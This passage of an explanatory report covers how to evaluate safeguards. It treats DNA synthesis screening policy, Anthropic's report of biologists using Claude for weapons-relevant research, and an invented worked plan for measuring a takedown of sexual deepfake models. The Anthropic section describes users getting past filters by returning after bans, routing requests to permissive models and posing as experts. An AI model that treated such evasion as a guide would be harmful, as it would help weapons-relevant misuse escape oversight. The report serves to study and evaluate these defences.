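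American rules have changed since then. In April 2024 the White House made screening by suppliers a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Compliance depended largely on suppliers' own reports. A policy of 5 November 2026 adds outside checks, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

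The new US rule on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) that Esvelt hopes it will lead suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule applies only in the United States and leaves out the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed.

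A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

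The phase-in offers a chance to measure the policy's effect. Suppliers that seek certification may already be better than the rest, so comparing the two groups only in 2028 would be misleading. An evaluator should test both groups now and again later. If wrongly filled orders fell from 60 to 10 per cent among certified suppliers and from 90 to 85 per cent among the others, the policy could plausibly account for 45 points of the 50-point fall among certified suppliers. In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, EBRC, an engineering-biology consortium, sets out plans for a broader test, with orders and customer profiles submitted through companies' normal channels.

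IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* also proposes explicit targets, which is unusual in this field. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, so a test should include harmless orders and count how many companies refuse them.

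The protection offered by the 90 per cent target depends on what happens after a refusal. If suppliers met the target, an attacker who chose one at random would have a 10 per cent chance of success. If nothing happened after a refusal and the attacker tried ten suppliers, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The share of refused test orders that reach the authorities, and how quickly they do, is therefore nearly as important as the share refused. IFP also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are weak, and this is a good reason to publish totals without company names.

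### Five cases from Anthropic

The substitute measures so far show how hard misuse would be, but not whether anyone is attempting it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. The company says it is not claiming that the biologists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

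The cases are most useful for learning what happens when a safeguard works. In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude, and banned the accounts. The operator was back within days, and the platform then began to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. An evaluator who counted blocked requests would have recorded a success, although the research continued and Claude later helped to edit its results.

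In another case, the filters confined a researcher studying bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped much more. Counting bans or messages would not show this partial success. It would be more useful to record which model a suspicious user ends up with and how capable it is.

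The filters let through most of the work in the other three cases. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two cases involved toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from known biological weapons, and concluded that the filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intentions. It recommends checking who users are and offering the most advanced biological help only to trusted ones.

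Five selected cases cannot show how common such work is. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" comes closer because it covered a defined group and period. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic repeated the search every few months with the same rules, the results could show a trend among the users it can identify. They would still provide little evidence about lone attackers, who have no institution for the search to find.

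Outsiders cannot check most of this. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking questions. The complaint is fair on the available evidence, since the report omits the details needed to check it. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples", but reading a report is not enough to verify the records behind it. An independent body with access to a random sample of flagged conversations could judge how serious they were and how often the filters had made a mistake.

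The newspaper's headline, that Anthropic "blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons", overstates the report. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, and says they are not evidence of an imminent attack.

### Whether substitutes are enough to act on

Developers already act on this kind of evidence. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution after its scores on the company's tests improved, without waiting to see whether anyone came to harm. The case for doing so is that a substitute can show how much a measure reduces risk even when nobody knows how large the risk is. In simplified form:

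yearly attacks = attempts × share that obtain the material × share that succeed in the laboratory

Suppose 95 per cent of attackers can obtain the material without screening, and screening cuts that to 10 per cent. The expected number of attacks falls by 89 per cent, whether there is one attempt a year or one a century. If the screening costs $100 million a year and an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, screening is worth paying for as long as the risk of an attack without it is above about 1 in 9,000 a year. A government can judge whether the risk is above that level without estimating it accurately.

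One objection is that these numbers measure safeguards rather than risk. The 89 per cent fall holds only if attackers have no other source, and Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it. If half of the attackers could get their material elsewhere, the fall would be only about 45 per cent. A supplier that learned what the test orders looked like could also pass every test and still miss a real attacker.

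The case for a restriction depends heavily on its cost. Even with the smaller fall of 45 per cent, screening would pay for itself at a risk above about 1 in 4,500 a year, so the objection hardly changes the decision. But suppose a government withheld a powerful biology model from everyone, at a cost of $20 billion a year in lost medical research, and cut the risk by 30 per cent. That would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above 6.7 per cent a year. Uplift trials, jailbreak tests and test orders cannot show whether the risk is that high. These substitutes are good enough for justifying cheap restrictions and choosing between them, but justifying expensive restrictions requires an estimate of the risk itself, which still rests mostly on expert judgement.

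Substitute measures are also more convincing when they show that a restriction is failing than when they show that it is working. If 36 of 38 suppliers fill a dangerous order, the barrier is plainly not working, and we can see that it should be fixed without knowing how many attackers there are. If all 38 refuse the order, the barrier has passed one test, but attackers may have another route.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. These measures are also easier to evaluate, because natural outbreaks are much more common than biological attacks. Researchers can compare how places with different levels of preparation cope with natural outbreaks.

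## A measurement plan worked through with numbers

Harmful models on public websites are common enough to count, unlike biological attacks, so a campaign to remove the models can be evaluated much more fully. This section uses an invented campaign and invented results. Several hosting sites form an alliance to delete image models that users have fine-tuned to turn ordinary photographs of adults into sexual images.

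The UK Government's *Magenta Book*, a guide to evaluation for central government, recommends starting with a theory of change, which sets out how an action should lead to the intended result and what has to be true at each step. Here, deletions should make the models harder to find, so that some would-be users give up and fewer people become victims. The guide also suggests listing reasons these steps might fail. For this campaign, they include replacement, displacement and copies that users already have, and the plan needs measures that would detect each one.

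### Estimating the hidden total

Before the alliance deletes anything, two teams search for the models in the same week without consulting each other. One team uses keywords and finds 300. The other follows links from forums and finds 200, of which 60 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 20 per cent of the first team's models. If it also found 20 per cent of all the models, its 200 are a fifth of the total:

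N ≈ 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied it to two lists of phishing sites. In *Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (2019), Bouchard used arrests and rearrests to estimate how many people in Quebec were at risk of arrest for offences involving amphetamine-type drugs.

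The two teams found 440 different models between them, so about 560 remain unseen. The estimated total has a margin of error of nearly 200 from chance alone. The method also depends on four assumptions, which *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* sets out for surveys of people.

| Assumption | How it could fail here | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays the same between searches | Uploaders add and delete models in the meantime | Too high |
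| The teams recognise every match | One team records titles and the other records files, so they miss 20 of the 60 matches | Too high (1,500) |
| The searches are independent | Both teams use the same keywords, so 120 models match | Too low (500) |
| Every model is equally easy to find | Popular models turn up on both lists and obscure ones on neither | Too low |

*Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, which used the method in Cambodia, warned that movement and missed matches would inflate its figures. The estimate can also be too high if the searches aren't independent. For example, if the teams divided the websites between them and only 30 models matched, the estimate would be 2,000.

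Unequal visibility is probably the most serious problem for this campaign. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* dealt with it by comparing the two lists and making separate estimates for groups that differed. The same approach could change the result here a great deal:

| | First search | Second search | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular models | 150 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
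| Obscure models | 150 | 100 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,800 |

An evaluator who had not separated the two groups would have reported 1,000 models instead of 1,800. A third list, perhaps from a victims' hotline, would help test whether the first two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. The rest of the example assumes that 1,000 is correct.

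### From 600 deletions to a net effect of 150

The sites keep searching and eventually delete 600 models. Within a year, 350 have returned, counting new models that took the place of deleted ones. Another 150 have appeared on a site outside the alliance that had none before. The number available is therefore:

1,000 − 600 + 350 + 150 = 900

The evaluator also needs to estimate how many sexual models there would have been without the campaign. For comparison, the evaluator tracks models that imitate the style of living artists, which the alliance does not target. Their number grew by 5 per cent over the same year. If the number of sexual models had grown at the same rate, there would now be 1,050, so the net effect is 150 models, or 14 per cent.

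| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models deleted | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Fall on the alliance's sites, compared with the expected number | (1,050 − 750) ÷ 1,050 | 29% |
| Fall on the alliance's sites | (1,000 − 750) ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Fall on all sites, compared with the expected number | (1,050 − 900) ÷ 1,050 | 14% |
| Fall on all sites | (1,000 − 900) ÷ 1,000 | 10% |

The approach comes from criminology. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises police to measure crime, before and after an operation, in the target area, in places where offenders might go instead, and in a similar area the operation could not have affected. In its invented example, crimes in the target area fall by 100, rise by 50 in one nearby area and fall by 25 in another, so the net reduction is 75. The fall in the second nearby area is called a diffusion of benefits,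 the opposite of displacement. A model campaign could have the same effect if sites outside the alliance tightened their own rules.

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which expresses displacement as a ratio. Here it is the change on the outside site divided by the change on the alliance's sites, both measured relative to the comparison category. The result is −0.5, which means displacement cancelled half of the improvement.

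The campaign must not affect the comparison category. If some uploaders responded to the deletions by making artist-style models instead, they would have caused part of the 5 per cent growth. If they caused all of it, the expected number would be 1,000 and the net effect only 100.

Returning models are also easy to miss. An exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original, but an uploader can change the fingerprint by slightly altering the file. If the evaluator overlooked 150 such copies, the true net effect would be zero. Repeating the two-team search after a year would help find disguised models, but it is too imprecise to replace tracking. With searches of the same quality, the difference between the expected and actual totals would have a margin of error of about 260 models either way, which is larger than the effect.

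The counting rules matter too. *How hard can it be to measure phishing?* (Moore and Clayton, 2010) describes companies that banks hired to remove fake websites. Some of these companies inflated their figures by counting hundreds of web addresses that all led to one page. The alliance could similarly inflate its figures by counting twelve compressed versions of one model as twelve deletions.

Moore and Clayton also found that fake sites lasted 13 hours on average when the company hired to remove them knew about them, and 112 hours when only a competitor had detected them. Average removal times, like delays before account bans, leave out what the campaigners miss, so the evaluator should also measure how long models stay online when only the outside team has found them.

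### Access, use, harm and cost

The number of models is still only a rough guide to how easily people can get one, so the plan includes other measures.

| Measure | Before | A year later | Who could collect it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: test searchers who get a working model within two hours | 80% | 65% | A university or testing institute | Sites delete only what the test's search terms find |
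| Access: median time to get one | 25 minutes | 70 minutes | The same testers | Testers leave out failed searches |
| Use: downloads a month | 500,000 | 450,000 | Hosting sites | Sites change what counts as a download, or uploaders run bots |
| Harm: adults who say they were victims in the past year | 1.0% | 0.9% | A national statistics office | The sponsor narrows the question |
| Harm: cases in public incident databases | 12 | 18 | Database editors | Campaigners submit only the cases that suit them |
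| Cost: lawful models among those deleted | n/a | 8% | Outside reviewers | Sites choose which deletions to review |
| Cost: staff time | n/a | 3,000 hours | Hosting sites | Sites leave out contractors and volunteers |

The test searchers would have ordinary computer skills and some training in the test procedure, and they would use photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. Each round needs new searchers, because people who had done the task before would be faster. With 40 searchers per round, the fall from 80 to 65 per cent could easily be due to chance. About 135 per round would give the evaluator a good chance of detecting a real fall of that size. A separate group of experienced users would show whether the campaign had stopped only beginners.

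Download totals have the flaws described earlier, but they can show whether the sites deleted the models people use most. Suppose 50 models account for 80 per cent of downloads, and all 50 return. Use would then fall very little, even if hundreds of unpopular models disappeared for good.

The victim survey most directly measures what the campaign is meant to change, but it is also the least likely to detect an effect of this size. Reliably detecting a 14 per cent fall in the share of adults who were victims, from 1.0 to 0.86 per cent, would take about 74,000 respondents each time. If 5 per cent of students were victims at the start, detecting the same relative fall among them would take only about 14,000. The evaluator should therefore survey the groups at highest risk, and should not treat an unclear result from a small national survey as proof that the campaign failed.

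Outside reviewers check a random sample of 100 deletions and find that 8 were mistakes, such as deletions of models that artists use to draw nude figures of imaginary people. That suggests about 48 mistakes among the 600 deletions, though the true number could plausibly be from 25 to 90. If 48 deletions were mistakes, the sites deleted 552 harmful models, and the net effect falls from 150 to 102, assuming the original 1,000 models and all those that returned were harmful.

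At $60 an hour, the staff time costs $180,000. That is $300 per deletion, but about $1,800 per net reduction of one harmful model. Comparisons with other uses of the money, such as helping victims or running adverts that warn users, should use the second figure.

### What incident databases can add

Incident databases collect reports of harm that involves AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers contribute to, and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor groups news articles automatically and may record an event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

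A rise in such counts has several possible causes. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case has to pass before it enters a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70 per cent of cases pass each stage, only 12 per cent pass all six. Publicity about the campaign could raise the rate at each stage, much as it can raise hotline reports. If the rate rose to 75 per cent, 18 per cent of cases would pass all six, and 12 recorded cases would become 18 without any increase in harm, which would explain the whole rise in the table.

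Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how misleading incident counts can be. Entries on the subject in the AI Incident Database represented 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad reports that did not describe individual cases. Using data on how many people use chatbots, the researchers estimated that conversations with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

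Deliberate misuse is harder to analyse in this way because attackers don't disclose what they do and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys and platform data instead.

Some indexes mix activity with harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an incident index for insurers and notes that the company disclosures it uses include banned accounts and deleted content as well as harm that may have occurred. The alliance's 600 deletions could therefore raise such an index even if they made people safer.

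Who reports an incident also affects what the databases contain. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases into 9,001 incidents and found that the companies that provide or use the AI systems reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, included no child's own account of what happened. European law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Someone who uploads a harmful model anonymously is unlikely to file a report at all.

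For this campaign, the databases would be most useful for details, such as which model an offender used and where they found it. An evaluator could also match the database entries with police records and apply capture–recapture to the two lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* did this with a news-based list of deaths and official death records. But journalists often learn about cases from the police, so the lists would probably overlap too much and the estimate of total cases would be too low.

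### Protecting the evaluation from the campaign

The evaluator has to collect the baseline before the first deletion. Several monthly readings would be better than one, since a single reading might coincide with a craze. An earlier edition of HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* points out that small changes in design, such as changing the order in which a programme starts in different places, can decide whether an evaluation can answer its main questions.

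The alliance could draw lots to decide which sites begin in January and which in July, then compare the two groups in the months between. Displacement can distort this comparison. If the January sites lose 100 models and 40 of them move to the July sites, the gap between the groups grows by 140, although the total has fallen by only 60. Starting all sites that share a language at the same time would reduce the problem, because users are more likely to move between sites they can read. The evaluator should still track the total across all sites.

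Staggering the start also leaves some harmful models online for longer. That is hard to justify if the alliance has enough staff to begin everywhere at once. If it doesn't, some sites have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random is as fair as any other method. Whatever the schedule, sites should immediately delete models that produce child sexual abuse material.

The alliance should also publish its criteria for success before it starts. It might count the campaign as a success only if, after a year, there are at least 25 per cent fewer models than expected, the success rate of test searchers has fallen by at least 20 percentage points, and no more than 5 per cent of deletions were mistakes. The invented campaign misses all three targets, with 14 per cent fewer models than expected, a 15-point fall in search success and mistakes in 8 per cent of deletions. Without criteria set in advance,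 the alliance could instead announce that it had deleted 60 per cent of the models.

Follow-up has to be long enough to see models return. Suppose only 60 had returned and 40 had moved after one month, leaving 500 available. An evaluator who stopped then would report a fall of about half. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that longer follow-up is generally better, but that most evaluations of crime prevention cover less than two years. DDoS attacks recovered within about six weeks of the first large takedown, while the methamphetamine market took up to eighteen months. Measuring after one, three, six, twelve and twenty-four months would cover both patterns.

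An outside evaluator should do this work, because organisations tend to choose figures that suit them. Moore and Clayton noted that British banks published large and growing counts of phishing attacks but counted as losses only the money they failed to recover, which kept the reported losses low. The evaluator needs direct access to the sites' records, payment that doesn't depend on the result, and a contractual right to publish without the alliance's approval.

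### Whether publishing the results helps offenders

The alliance may object that publishing the results would help the people it is trying to stop, and for some of the data this is a real risk. If one site deletes 90 per cent of harmful models and another deletes 20 per cent, uploaders who saw both figures would choose the second site. The evaluator's search terms would show uploaders which words to avoid, and a list of surviving models would help users find them.

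The overall results are much less useful to an offender. Uploaders can already see whether their own models are online, and they learn little more from knowing that 900 models remain instead of an expected 1,050. The evaluator can therefore publish the overall results at once and delay or restrict the rest.

| Information | Possible release |
|---|---|
| Total number of models, net effect, error rate and costs | Immediately, for all sites combined |
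| Results of the access tests | Immediately, but without the search terms or the names of the models |
| Detection and deletion rates for each site | To each site at once, and to the public after the site has had time to improve |
| Search terms and model fingerprints | Only to hosting sites and approved researchers |

In its guide, the UK Government similarly asks for greater transparency when an evaluation is costly, high-profile or novel, but accepts that sensitive data may limit what evaluators can release.

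Combining figures offers less protection when the alliance is small. If it has only two sites, each can work out the other's results from the total, and so can an outsider who knows one site's results. Broad ranges would then be safer than exact figures. Delay also keeps researchers and victims' groups from pressing a weak site to improve, because they don't know which one it is.

Campaigners can also cause harm by keeping information from each other. The phishing sites that lasted 112 hours did so partly because competing companies did not share their lists. The hosting sites should therefore exchange fingerprints even if they never publish them.

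The alliance could also use a delay to hide a bad result. To prevent this, it should announce the release date before it knows the findings and give an auditor a sealed copy of the full results. The auditor could then confirm that the published figures match the originals, without revealing the search terms.
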